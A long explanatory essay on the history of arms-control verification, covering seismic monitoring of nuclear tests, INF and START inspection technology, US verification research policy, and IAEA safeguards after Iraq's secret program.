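A government planning to cheat with a 300-kiloton test would have about a one-in-40 chance that the other side would measure 150 kilotons or less, and an equal chance that the other side would measure more than 600. It could not control the direction of the error, and each further test would give the other side another chance to measure a clear violation.

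Seismologists could also reduce the random error by combining independent measurements, for example of body waves, surface waves and waves trapped in the Earth's crust. If each of Z methods has an uncertainty factor K, the combined factor is

F = e^(ln K / √Z)

With K = 2, combining two methods gives an uncertainty factor of about 1.6, and combining three gives about 1.5. Combining methods does not reduce an error they all share, such as a wrong correction for geology. To remove that error, somebody had to measure explosions of known yield at the Soviet site.

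The 1974 treaty required each side, after ratification, to give the other the yields of two past tests in each geologically distinct testing area. But the Senate did not approve the treaty, in part because some senators doubted that the United States could measure Soviet yields. Without ratification, the data that might have eased those doubts stayed secret until 1988.

### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

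In 1979 the Carter administration proposed placing an American seismic station at Obninsk, near Moscow, and the Soviets accepted a few months later. By then the Soviet Union had intervened in Afghanistan, and the United States decided that new controls on technology exports prevented it from supplying the equipment.

In May 1986 a private American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, broke the deadlock by signing an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. American and Soviet scientists then set up three temporary seismic stations around the Kazakh test site. The Soviet Union had stopped testing the previous August, so at first the stations could record only earthquakes and other distant events, but these recordings could still show how well the local rock carried seismic waves.

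In September 1987 the two sides also set off three chemical explosions in Kazakhstan to calibrate the instruments. Khalturin and colleagues list two charges of 9 tons, which registered magnitudes of about 3.1, and one of 20 tons, which blew out of the ground and registered only 2.7. The charges were too small to settle the argument over 150-kiloton tests, but they gave seismologists explosions of known size inside the Soviet Union.

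In 1987 members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey install twelve seismic stations in the Soviet Union. The Reagan administration rejected the idea while criticizing seismologists for having no data from there. In April 1988 a consortium of American universities, the Geological Survey and the Soviet Academy agreed on a longer program. By the early 1990s eleven of its stations were operating across the former Soviet Union, and a similar number in the United States were sending data to Russia.

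### The cable in the next hole

President Reagan wanted to renegotiate the threshold treaty around a different technique, called CORRTEX. Engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole drilled about ten meters from the one containing the bomb. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up. Instruments at the surface record how quickly the cable shortens, and analysts calculate the yield from that speed and the properties of the rock.

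This method, which officials called a direct measurement, also estimates yield from the motion of rock. If engineers misjudged the distance between the bomb and the cable by one meter, the estimate for a 150-kiloton test could be wrong by about 50 kilotons. Analysts also had to choose which few milliseconds of the recording to use. For an American test of 62 kilotons in granite, one window gave values from 45 to 175 kilotons, averaging 110. A narrower window, chosen with knowledge of earlier tests in similar rock, gave an average of 60.

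The administration expected CORRTEX to be accurate to within a factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons in familiar rock. The Office of Technology Assessment thought well-calibrated seismic methods could do about as well. Seismic methods also work on unannounced tests. CORRTEX requires the host's permission to drill beside the bomb, so it would be useless for policing a complete ban.

Van der Vink and Paine argue that the method's limitations were part of its appeal to some officials. Both had reason to favor seismology, since one worked for the university consortium and the other for the environmental group that had set up the 1986 stations. But they quote Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official who opposed a test ban. He wrote in 1988 that officials hoping to slow progress toward a ban saw the method's limitations as virtues.

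In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure one of its nuclear tests. Several dozen Soviet scientists came to Nevada for the American test in August, and the Soviet test followed at Semipalatinsk in September. The *Washington Post* reported that CORRTEX, the American cable method, had measured the Nevada explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit of 150. According to the Soviet news agency TASS, Soviet seismic stations measured it at 140. The excess in the American readings was within CORRTEX's stated error, so it did not show a violation, but the Reagan administration had been less forgiving of similar readings from Soviet tests.

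The experiment's lasting benefit was that its results supported the separate seismic formulas seismologists had already worked out for the two test sites. The National Academies count this among the triumphs of American monitoring research.

The two governments then negotiated long verification protocols covering cable measurements, seismic stations and inspections. The Senate unanimously approved the treaty on September 25, 1990, sixteen years after Nixon signed it. The Soviet Union conducted its last nuclear test a month later, before the treaty entered into force, so the United States never used the new procedures on a Soviet explosion.

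### What the 1996 treaty took over

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits nuclear explosions of any size. Hall (2026) recounts in *30 years later* that negotiators at the Geneva conference, which worked by consensus, failed to agree on a final text in August 1996. Supporters instead took the treaty to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it in September.

The treaty's monitoring provisions drew heavily on the Group's work. The treaty kept the arrangement of national data centers and a single international center, and the two tiers of seismic stations, 50 primary and 120 auxiliary. The Norwegian seismologist Ringdal (1996) judged seismic monitoring the most developed of the treaty's four technologies, largely because of the Group. Negotiators modeled the other three networks on the seismic one. They consist of 11 hydroacoustic stations that detect explosions at sea, 60 infrasound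 stations that detect very low-pitched sound in the air, and 80 stations that sample the air for radioactive material.

Together these make up the International Monitoring System, with 321 planned stations and 16 laboratories. More than 300 of the stations now exist, according to Kalau (2026), *More than 300 seismic, underwater and atmospheric listening stations*. The treaty organization's analysts send data and bulletins to member governments and leave it to those governments to judge whether anyone has cheated, as the Group's plan would have done.

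The Group prepared an international seismic exchange for the complete ban it expected. Counting from 1976, the exchange took twenty years to become part of a treaty and almost 24 to reach a permanent center in Vienna. For much of that time, governments were not negotiating a ban. Once they decided to negotiate, the Group could move from choosing its third test in 1993 to running it at full scale in January 1995, because it had already rehearsed most of the steps.

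Calibration continued after the treaty opened for signature. In 1999 Frode Ringdal of NORSAR, the Norwegian seismic institute, began an international effort to correct the locations that the network calculated. Specialists from about twenty countries met each year for five years, and NORSAR considers the results essential to the network's calibration.

### North Korea and India

North Korea's six announced nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017 have been the best trial of the network so far. The network was still incomplete at the time of the first test, in October 2006, but more than 20 of its seismic stations detected the explosion, which was thought to be smaller than a kiloton. Two weeks later, a station in northern Canada detected radioactive xenon that matched a release from the test site. Such gas can show that an explosion was nuclear, which seismic waves alone cannot. But it does not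 always escape, and the network found none after the 2009 test.

North Korea's sixth test, in September 2017, had a magnitude of about 6.1. That implies a yield of roughly 160 kilotons using the Kazakh constants and roughly 490 using the Nevada constants. North Korea has never supplied a test's yield for calibration, so outside estimates still depend on assumptions about depth and rock, much as American estimates of Soviet yields did in 1976.

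Kalau writes that the stations have never missed a confirmed test. This is a weaker claim than it seems, since a test that no station detected would be hard to confirm. One possible miss came on May 13, 1998, when the prototype system was running. India announced that it had carried out two tests of less than a kiloton that day, but seismologists found no signal from either. The explosions may have been smaller than India said, or the sandy ground may have muffled them.

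### Very small tests

A network designed to find kiloton explosions cannot rule out a nuclear test with a yield of a few tons or less. In the early 1990s, some experts feared that even small kiloton-range tests would be hidden among blasts at the world's mines and quarries. Khalturin and colleagues estimated that if all such blasts shook the ground as efficiently as a nuclear test, they would produce thousands of events a year between magnitudes 3.5 and 4.5. The actual number was about a hundred times smaller, partly because mining companies usually fire many charges a fraction of a second apart, which weakens the signal. The lower number left fewer suspicious events to explain but did not solve the problem of decoupling.

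The problem became a public dispute in February 2026. US officials accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on June 22, 2020, near its old test site at Lop Nor, and of using decoupling to hide its testing. They cited a magnitude 2.75 event recorded at a monitoring station in Kazakhstan. China denied the accusation. Robert Floyd, head of the treaty organization, said the station had recorded two very small events twelve seconds apart, and that their cause could not be determined from those data alone. He said the network could detect nuclear tests with yields of about 500 tons or more.

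A rough calculation shows why the seismic record was inconclusive. If rock at Lop Nor behaves like rock at Semipalatinsk, an ordinary buried explosion of magnitude 2.75 would have a yield of about 5 tons, which a mining company could easily produce with chemical explosives. A cavity big enough for full decoupling can weaken the signal by a factor of about 70, or 1.85 magnitude units, so the same reading would then correspond to around 1.5 kilotons. The formula for converting magnitude to yield is uncertain for events this small, and a small earthquake might also explain the signal.

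On September 30, 2026, the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives underground to improve its ability to detect low-yield nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the explosion took place in a tunnel and imitated a decoupled test. Governments are still collecting data on how well decoupling works, sixty-seven years after Albert Latter's calculations reached the Soviet negotiators.

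### Operating without a treaty in force

The treaty enters into force only when 44 named countries, all of which had nuclear reactors in the 1990s, have ratified it. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999. Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023. That left nine ratifications missing, including those of the United States, China, India and North Korea.

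The treaty requires its monitoring system to be ready when it takes effect, so the system had to be built beforehand. In November 1996 the countries that had signed created a commission in Vienna to build it, and they have paid for it ever since. A government can therefore host stations and receive data without ratifying the treaty. Seismic stations are also fairly easy for a host to accept, because they record distant events and reveal little about the host's own weapons. Many governments also value the data for other uses, such as tsunami warnings.

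On-site inspection has been harder to put into practice early. Inspectors have held large field exercises, but no country has to admit them until the treaty is in force. A member could then request an inspection covering up to 1,000 square kilometers, but at least 30 of the 51 governments on the treaty's executive council would have to approve it. Such an inspection might have shown what happened near Lop Nor, but the council does not yet exist.

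## 1983–1991: Inspection tools developed in haste for missile treaties

Seismologists spent decades preparing to monitor a test ban, but the United States did little to prepare for missile inspections. Washington had proposed on-site inspection for more than thirty years, and Moscow had nearly always refused. American agencies came to think extensive inspection would never be possible and relied on satellites and other national technical means. The Office of Technology Assessment found that when talks on two missile treaties began in the early 1980s, the agencies had commissioned relatively little research on equipment for inspectors, except for detecting nuclear tests and for the safeguards that keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons.

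The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty eliminated all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, about 2,700 in total. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) limited longer-range missiles and bombers.

### The end of Soviet refusal

In September 1986 the Soviet Union, the United States and 33 European countries agreed to admit inspectors to large military exercises, with no right of refusal. In late August 1987 an American team inspected a Soviet exercise involving 16,500 troops and 425 tanks. Joseph Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (1993), the official history of the US inspection agency, counts only five such inspections by all 35 countries that year. The INF Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed on December 8, 1987, allowed the two governments to carry out more than 340 inspections in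 its first year.

Engineers developed the equipment for these inspections while diplomats were still negotiating the treaty. INF negotiations began in 1980, broke off in 1983 and resumed in 1985. In late 1983 the office of the US Defense Secretary asked Sandia National Laboratories, a nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, to study how inspectors might monitor the gates and fence of a missile factory. Sandia studied the general concept for three years without focusing on a particular design. In late 1986, officials asked it to build a full-scale demonstration within three months. That facility became the prototype for the American inspection post in the Soviet Union, according to Sandia's *Verification of Arms Control Treaties* (1989).

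The Pentagon created the On-Site Inspection Agency in January 1988, a month after the signing. The treaty entered into force on June 1, and inspections began in July. But the two governments did not sign a memorandum on detailed inspection procedures until December 21, 1989, six years after Sandia's first study and nearly eighteen months after the first inspectors arrived.

The Office of Technology Assessment thought the laboratories had responded well under this pressure. It partly credited the Department of Energy's modest long-term spending, which had kept expertise available. It also thought the officials who designed the inspections might have done better with earlier research to draw on.

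### Watching a factory gate

The hardest monitoring problem was distinguishing the SS-20, which the Soviet Union now had to eliminate, from the SS-25, a long-range missile that remained legal. Workers at Votkinsk, a closed city in the Ural region, had assembled the SS-20 and were still assembling the SS-25. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters and railcars. One of the few differences was the length of the second stage, which was 2.87 meters on the SS-20 and 3.07 meters on the SS-25. Inspectors had to detect this 20-centimeter difference while the missile was in its canister inside a railcar.

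The treaty's solution was portal monitoring, a permanent watch on everything that leaves a site. Up to 30 Americans could live beside the plant but could not enter it. They watched its exits around the clock and patrolled the 4.7-kilometer perimeter. Infrared sensors recorded the outline of passing trucks and trains, and inspectors measured any railcar large enough to hold a banned missile. If the railcar contained a missile, a cable would pull the railcar through CargoScan, an X-ray machine that measured the length and diameter of the missile's second stage. Eight times a year, inspectors could also choose a missile and look into its opened canister.

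CargoScan was not ready when the inspectors arrived. Soviet officials first had to approve its technical documents, and Soviet engineers had to finish a building for it. The Americans then had to ship, install and test it, after which the Soviets had to approve the operating procedures. Hughes Technical Services did not win the contract for the American technicians until June 1988, after the treaty had entered into force, so teams trained for other inspections covered the first six weeks.

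Until the X-ray machine worked, the eight canister openings were the main protection against a disguised SS-20. If the plant shipped 100 missiles in a year and ten of them were SS-20s in SS-25 canisters, eight random openings would have about a 58 percent chance of finding at least one. With only one SS-20, the chance would be 8 percent. These odds might deter a government from rebuilding a large banned force, but the United States did not consider its monitoring fully operational without the X-rays.

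Technicians installed the last major part of CargoScan in January 1990, and the Americans declared the system ready. In late February Soviet officials objected to several aspects of its use, including X-ray safety, joint operating procedures and storing its data on magnetic tape. On March 1 a missile left the plant, and the American commander asked to scan it. The Soviets refused because they had not yet accepted the machine. The railcar carrying the missile then sat under observation in the American compound until March 9, when plant officials announced they were taking it out. They opened the missile's canister for the inspectors but sent out two more missiles the same day without X-rays.

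Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister. Specialists from both countries spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns without reducing what the machine could measure. By the end of March, some twenty months after the inspectors had arrived, the machine was scanning railcars. The Soviet objection to the tapes was an ordinary certification problem, which engineers and lawyers could have worked through before the machine was in place and a missile was waiting.

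The Soviet Union received matching rights at a plant in Magna, Utah, where the Hercules company had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile. Between 400 and 500 vehicles entered and left in a typical week. The Soviets chose not to install an X-ray machine, and a visual check was usually enough. They measured large cargo with a tape measure and a fixed measuring rod to check for anything as big as the Pershing's first stage. These simple tools worked because Hercules was not making a legal missile that closely resembled a banned one.

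Inspectors at the two posts could not detect a secret factory elsewhere. General Roland Lajoie, the inspection agency's first director, said in 1988 that inspectors could look only for specific information at specific sites. Finding other sites still depended on satellites and other intelligence. Portal monitoring under the INF Treaty continued until May 31, 2001, according to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. START also included portal monitoring, and the US State Department's *Annex 9 to the Inspection Protocol* lists the equipment each side could install under that treaty.

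### One warhead or three

The Soviet Union planned to convert some SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases, and American negotiators worried that an SS-25 canister in the field might contain an SS-20. Inspectors at the bases could use the number of nuclear warheads to distinguish the missiles, since an SS-20 carried three and an SS-25 only one. The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* mentions that missiles left the Votkinsk factory without their warheads, so this method would not have worked there.

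The plutonium in a warhead constantly emits fast neutrons, some of which pass through the missile's canister. Three warheads produce a different neutron pattern outside the canister than one does. The treaty gave inspectors the right to measure this pattern, but the United States had not finished a suitable detector when it signed. *Neutron detection as a tool to monitor the Intermediate Nuclear Forces Treaty* (Marlow, 1991) describes the work as starting from a "vague mention" of radiation detection in the treaty. Sandia led a twelve-month effort to complete the detector, which also needed approval from the Soviet Union and US export-control officials.

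The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, an online chapter of Harahan's history, explains the procedure. In the summer of 1989 an American team measured missiles at one SS-20 base and one SS-25 base. Their Soviet escorts confirmed the readings, which became the benchmarks. On later visits to a converted base, inspectors set up the detector outside each canister and compared its reading with the benchmark. If the two differed by 50 percent or less, they accepted the missile as legal. Otherwise, the Soviets had to open the canister. The inspectors could also choose one canister at random and have it opened, whatever the detector showed.

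A margin of 50 percent was enough because the inspectors needed to distinguish only one warhead from three, which is much easier than inspecting the warheads themselves. If an SS-25 gave a benchmark reading of 100, anything from 50 to 150 would pass, while an SS-20 with three similar warheads might read around 300. This is a simplification, because the actual comparison used a pattern of readings. A host might try to hide the extra neutrons with shielding, which is one reason the random opening was useful. The wide margin also let the inspectors use a fairly crude measurement that revealed little about warhead design.

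Inspectors kept using the detector after its original job ended, relying on it under START and its successor, New START, to confirm that objects the host called non-nuclear were non-nuclear. After about thirty years, the maintenance team was telephoning retired suppliers to find spare parts, according to Sandia Lab News' *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections*. Sandia designed a replacement that cut the weight of a full set from about 200 pounds to 120, and Russian specialists examined it for 30 days before inspectors could use it. The treaties needed fewer than 24 sets, too few for a private company to make a profit, so a verification method can depend on public money long after the research is over.

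### Tags for mobile missiles

START presented a different problem because it permitted mobile missiles up to a limit. Analysts can count fixed silos in satellite photographs, but a missile on a truck or train can move between one photograph and the next. American negotiators proposed attaching a tag to every permitted missile. If inspectors found a missile without a genuine tag, they would have proof of a violation without counting the others, just as finding any missile would prove a violation under a ban.

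A tag is useful only if nobody can copy it or move it to another missile. With Sandia's reflective particle tag, sometimes called glitter paint, an inspector would mix tiny reflective crystals into clear plastic, paint the mixture onto a rocket motor and harden it with ultraviolet light, which would fix the crystals at random positions and angles. The inspector would then shine light on the tag and record the pattern of reflections. On the next visit, an inspector would repeat the readings and compare them with the originals. A forger would have to reproduce the positions and angles of thousands of particles, and anyone who peeled off the tag would probably disturb them.

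*US START TID Development Program* (Fuller, 2006) is an account of the research by Jim Fuller, who managed it for the Department of Energy in the early 1990s. Sandia began work on a tag for rocket motors in the mid-1980s. Around 1988 or 1989, another weapons laboratory, Lawrence Livermore, defeated the first version in a test for the US military's Joint Staff. Officials then supported a much larger program at seven laboratories, in which one laboratory would develop a tag and another would try to defeat it. The researchers tried fiber-optic seals, electronic tags, microscopic images of plastic casts, and lumps of steel wool with distinctive electrical properties. The two methods that survived were an improved reflective particle tag and an ultrasonic scan that used irregularities in the missile's own casing as its identifier. The whole effort cost about $30 million over six years.

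The program had few formal criteria for success, and Fuller remarks that the target "was not always static". Its scientists assumed that a cheater would have an unlimited budget and that no inspector would be present. Officials judging the tags also wanted to know whether non-scientists could apply and read them, and whether doing so might damage a missile or expose secrets.

The Office of Technology Assessment made a similar criticism. In December 1989, well into the START negotiations, the United States was ready to show the Soviets the particle tag. Research up to then had concentrated on the tag and its reader. Nobody had systematically worked out who would read the tags, where and when they would do it, or how analysts would draw conclusions from the results. One reason may be that the United States had for years officially sought to ban mobile long-range missiles altogether, which gave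 officials little incentive to plan how to count them.

An example shows why these questions deserved an early answer. Suppose a country had 100 tagged missiles and 20 illegal, untagged ones. If inspectors could examine ten of the 120 at random, they would have about an 85 percent chance of finding an illegal one. If the host could keep the illegal missiles away from the places open to inspection, the chance would be zero, however difficult the tags were to forge. Past some point, making tags harder to forge would help less than gaining access to more places.

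START, which the two countries signed on July 31, 1991, used neither of the advanced tags. Each country instead supplied and applied its own unique identifiers. The US State Department's *Annex 6 to the Inspection Protocol* gave inspectors the right to read the identifier on a mobile missile's launch canister, or on the missile's first stage if they could see it without opening the canister. Inspectors could use these identifiers to detect an unmarked missile or two missiles with the same mark, but a host country could copy them far more easily than a random pattern of crystals.

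Fuller says he did not know the strategy behind this decision. He suggests that one or both governments may have found the advanced tags too complicated or too intrusive, or that political convenience decided the matter. The negotiators may also have judged correctly that simple identifiers were enough alongside satellites, data exchanges and inspections. The research was later used elsewhere, including in work on monitoring containers of nuclear material. *Passive Optical Tag for Complex Geometric Applications with Non-Contact Reader*, by Smartt, Sinclair and colleagues, describes a later generation of the particle tag. These later uses support the case for funding components early, but the decision not to use the advanced tags in the treaty shows that finishing a component does not ensure that governments will agree to use it.

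### Three time frames and the money behind them

In March 1990, more than eight months late, the executive branch sent Congress a report on how it organized verification research. The report divided the work into three time frames:

- **Under 12 months:** engineers turn existing technology into equipment for a known and immediate need, such as portal monitoring.
- **12 to 36 months:** researchers adapt technology that is nearly complete to rules still under negotiation. Tags were the example.
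- **3 to 10 years:** researchers develop concepts and technologies that might serve several kinds of agreement, without tying them to one treaty.

These periods describe how soon a government expects to need something, and the lead time may be much longer. Portal monitoring was the report's example of a quick response, yet more than three years passed between the order for a three-month demonstration and the first routine X-ray at Votkinsk. Much of that time was spent on negotiation, construction and Soviet approval, which the laboratories could not speed up by themselves. The tags took about six years, twice the upper limit of their category.

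The Department of Energy spent about $130 million on verification technology in the 1990 fiscal year. Around $75 million of this went to monitoring nuclear tests, including $43 million for satellites that watched for tests above ground. The remaining $55 million or so had to cover every other current and future treaty. The Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency spent another $35 million, divided as follows:

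| Agreement | Spending in 1990 |
|---|---:|
| START | $17.1 million |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | $14.5 million |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | $2.7 million |
| Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty | $1.0 million |

The Defense Nuclear Agency's budget tripled to about $107 million in 1991, so funding could grow quickly once officials saw an immediate need. A Pentagon working group was also supposed to consider longer-term technology, but according to the report to Congress, the group did not have enough money to do so.

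The spending also favored devices over studies of how they would work together. One such study, on verifying limits on conventional forces in Europe, began in late 1989 with a budget of about $1 million. The researchers still had not delivered the study some months after governments signed the treaty. Another study, on chemical weapons, began six years after the United States submitted a draft treaty.

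The Office of Technology Assessment gave an example from Lawrence Livermore of what a broader analysis could offer. Imagine that a country wants to build a banned weapon in secret. It can make the parts in one of two ways, which have a 90 percent and an 80 percent chance of escaping detection. It can then assemble them in one of two ways, with chances of 70 and 60 percent. Deployment has a 90 percent chance of escaping detection. If the chances are independent, the safest route for the cheater has an overall chance of

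0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.567

Now suppose that a new sensor reduces the chance of hiding the first way of making parts from 90 percent to 50. The cheater can switch to the other way, and the overall chance falls only to

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504

An expensive improvement has accomplished very little. The probabilities in such a model are guesses, as its designers acknowledged, but writing them down shows experts where they disagree and which sensor might be worth paying for.

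### Nobody in charge

Congress had given the job of coordinating this research to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, a small body that advised the president. By 1990 the agency's own budget for outside research was less than half a million dollars a year. Its coordinating committee met once or twice a year, and some of the main officials responsible for verification policy had never heard of it. The agency announced a new science adviser's office in May 1990 but had not appointed the adviser by February 1991. Other committees brought departments together, but none had authority over the whole program. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the country had no coherent long-term program partly because no one was responsible for creating one.

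Fuller recalls monthly Pentagon meetings devoted almost entirely to tagging, attended by members of a small, influential group with ties to a special adviser to the president. A tag could enter the American negotiating position only if the participants approved it. Scientists often could not tell which interests the participants were protecting. This arrangement let officials choose among finished devices but gave the laboratories little guidance on what to develop.

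Officials had their own complaints about the laboratories. One participant in the policy process told the Office of Technology Assessment that designing verification was a job for policymakers, who had to weigh costs, benefits and intrusiveness as well as technical performance. This person said some laboratory studies contained useful ideas, but many repeated earlier work or proposed measures that officials had ruled out long ago. An interagency group had studied monitoring measures extensively in the mid-1980s, and both treaties used many of its proposals.

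The Office of Technology Assessment replied that researchers could have produced more relevant ideas if they had known the constraints in advance. Policy planners usually turned to verification only when negotiations were close or already under way, so the laboratories received urgent requests to solve poorly defined problems. I think both complaints could be true, since officials could have rejected proposals that broke rules they had never explained to the researchers.

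The Office of Technology Assessment set out six ways to organize the work:

| Arrangement | What it would involve | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo | Keep the existing committees, perhaps with more pressure from Congress | Long-term research would remain weak |
| Incremental changes | Report budgets more clearly, prepare joint decision papers and write a long-term plan | Agencies could ignore the plan |
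| Lead agency | Let one existing agency propose the research agenda for the whole government | It could not control how the others spent their money |
| Funding agency | Route most research money through one existing agency | Other departments would resist losing control |
| Research "czar" | Create an office to direct all the research | Its influence might depend on the president's continuing interest |
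| New arms control agency | Combine research, policy, negotiation and implementation | Existing departments would lose staff and money, and the agency might favor treaties for its own sake |

Choosing a lead agency would have been awkward. The Department of Energy had the most experience and the largest budget, but it also tested and produced warheads, which could conflict with some arms control goals. The On-Site Inspection Agency would use the equipment, but it was busy with inspections and had little involvement in policy decisions. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had the legal mandate but lacked the staff, money and influence.

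The Office of Technology Assessment thought each arrangement would improve somewhat on the improvised approach of the 1980s, but it did not recommend one. It expected a plausible expansion of the research to cost tens of millions of dollars a year, so the larger obstacle was persuading departments to give up money or authority. A year later, GAO's *Arms Control* (1992), a review by the US Congress's audit agency, concluded that the agencies still needed stronger coordination.

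## 1991–1997: Nuclear safeguards rebuilt after Iraq's secret program

American inspectors arrived at Votkinsk before their main instrument was ready, but inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had equipment, procedures and a legal agreement in Iraq long before 1991. They visited the country's main nuclear research center twice a year and still missed a weapons program that employed thousands of people, some of them at that center.

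The IAEA, founded in 1957, carries out checks, called safeguards, that governments do not use civilian nuclear material for weapons. It published its first safeguards rules in 1961, so it had some years of practice when the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968. The NPT took effect in 1970 and required every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. A committee then negotiated a standard safeguards agreement, which the IAEA's governing board approved in 1971. The work went quickly compared with the test ban and missile cases, probably because the committee could build on existing inspections.

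### Keeping accounts of nuclear material

The standard text, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972), sets up something like a financial audit. Each government first declares the nuclear material that falls under the agreement. Operators divide their plants into areas where they can measure whatever enters and leaves, and the government reports changes monthly. From time to time the operators measure everything actually present and compare it with the books:

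material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − measured closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kilograms of plutonium, receives 500 and ships 450. It should have 350 kilograms left, but staff can find only 347. The missing 3 kilograms may be stuck in pipes, may reflect small measurement errors, or may have gone to a weapons program. The IAEA therefore has to state how accurate each balance is. If the measurements are good only to within 10 kilograms, a shortfall of 3 means very little. Plants that process large amounts of powder or liquid have this problem more than reactors do, because inspectors can count reactor fuel as separate items.

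Inspectors also put seals on containers and install cameras, so that they do not have to measure everything again on every visit.

The aim is to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" in time. The IAEA's glossary defines this as roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacturing. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium it is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the form of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. (Natural uranium contains only 0.7 percent of it. Enrichment raises the share, and uranium counts as highly enriched from 20 percent.)

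The deadline depends on how long a government would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb:

| Starting material | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days |
| Their oxides and other unirradiated compounds | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months |
| Uranium below 20 percent enrichment | 3–12 months |

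These estimates assume that the government has already built and tested everything else it needs. They do not include the time other countries would need to respond.

### How many items to check

Inspectors cannot measure every container in a large store, so they check a random sample. Suppose the store holds N items and the operator has falsified d of them, for example by replacing the plutonium with a dummy. If inspectors check n items, each falsified one has a chance of about 1 − n/N of escaping the sample. The chance that all of them escape is about (1 − n/N)^d. Inspectors decide what risk β of missing every falsified item they will accept, set the expression equal to β, and solve for n:

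n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))

With 1,000 items, 10 of them falsified, and a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, β is 0.05 and

n ≈ 1,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/10)) = 1,000 × (1 − 0.741) ≈ 259

This assumes that inspectors recognize a falsified item when they check it. If the operator has removed only part of the contents, recognizing it may require a slow measurement.

The value of d depends on the significant quantity. If each item holds 0.8 kilograms of plutonium, a cheater needs ten of them to collect 8 kilograms. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* proposes cutting the significant quantities to about one-eighth of their current values. A cheater would then need only two items, and inspectors would have to check about 776 of the 1,000, three times as many as before.

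N counts only the items on the operator's list. If a government keeps ten more items at a secret site, none of the listed items is falsified, so inspectors could check all 1,000 and find them in order. If the secret site drew on declared stocks, the resulting gap in the accounts might give inspectors an indirect clue. But a government with its own unreported supply of uranium would leave no such gap.

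### Why the system concentrated on declared sites

Countries with nuclear industries did not want inspectors to slow their plants or learn their industrial secrets. Some also thought it unfair to require safeguards only of countries without nuclear weapons. Japan and the European Community's members without nuclear weapons opposed a draft that did this in 1967, according to *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy*, an account by the US State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation.

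The 1971 text therefore required the IAEA to request only the minimum information it needed and to avoid interfering in peaceful work. On routine visits, inspectors could go only to "strategic points" agreed in advance. For each reactor in a country, the IAEA was allowed at most one sixth of a person-year of routine inspection annually, or about two months of one inspector's work.

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Environmental Monitoring for Nuclear Safeguards* (1995) explains that the IAEA assumed national intelligence agencies would find secret plants. Yet Davis and Kay, two of the inspectors in Iraq, wrote in their article *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992) that the IAEA's directors had a policy of not working with intelligence agencies. Davis and Kay thought the IAEA would probably have rejected information from these agencies if offered it.

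The narrow focus came as much from practice as from law. *INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years* (1997), named after the document number of the standard agreement, points out that the agreement gave the IAEA the right and the obligation to apply safeguards to all material in peaceful activities, whether or not a government had declared it. The agreement also allowed "special inspections" at additional places if the IAEA could not do its job with the information it had. But the IAEA first had to consult the government and needed some reason to name a particular place. Before the Gulf War, it had never used this power to look for a secret site.

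American officials had questioned the narrow reading after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. They commissioned a study of the negotiating record to establish what the drafters had intended. The study was finished in 1984, and the government kept it confidential until 1996.

### What inspectors found in Iraq

Iraq had been a member of the NPT since 1969. The IAEA regularly inspected two reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store at Tuwaitha, the research center near Baghdad. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992), by a former member of the inspection team, states that these areas covered not much more than a quarter of the site. Inspectors had no routine access to the rest.

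In April 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare and give up everything it could use to make nuclear weapons. The first inspectors arrived in May with far broader rights of access than safeguards had ever given them. They soon located most of the material that had been under safeguards. They also photographed a plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, where Iraq claimed to make transformers. The plant's huge electricity supply did not fit that claim.

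Veterans of the American wartime bomb project studied the photographs and helped to identify Iraq's enrichment process as electromagnetic separation, in which a magnet bends a beam of electrically charged uranium atoms. The lighter uranium-235 follows a tighter curve, so a collector can catch it separately. The United States had abandoned the method after the Second World War as inefficient. Davis and Kay write that intelligence agencies, the IAEA and independent experts all made a major error by failing to consider it. Iraqi engineers had started from unclassified American data and added modern electronic controls, using parts that no export rules covered.

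A defector provided more details. On June 28 inspectors chased and photographed a convoy of about 100 trucks carrying the equipment away from a military camp. Iraq admitted to three enrichment methods on July 7. Davis and Kay estimated that the whole program had cost $5 billion to $10 billion over a decade and employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers.

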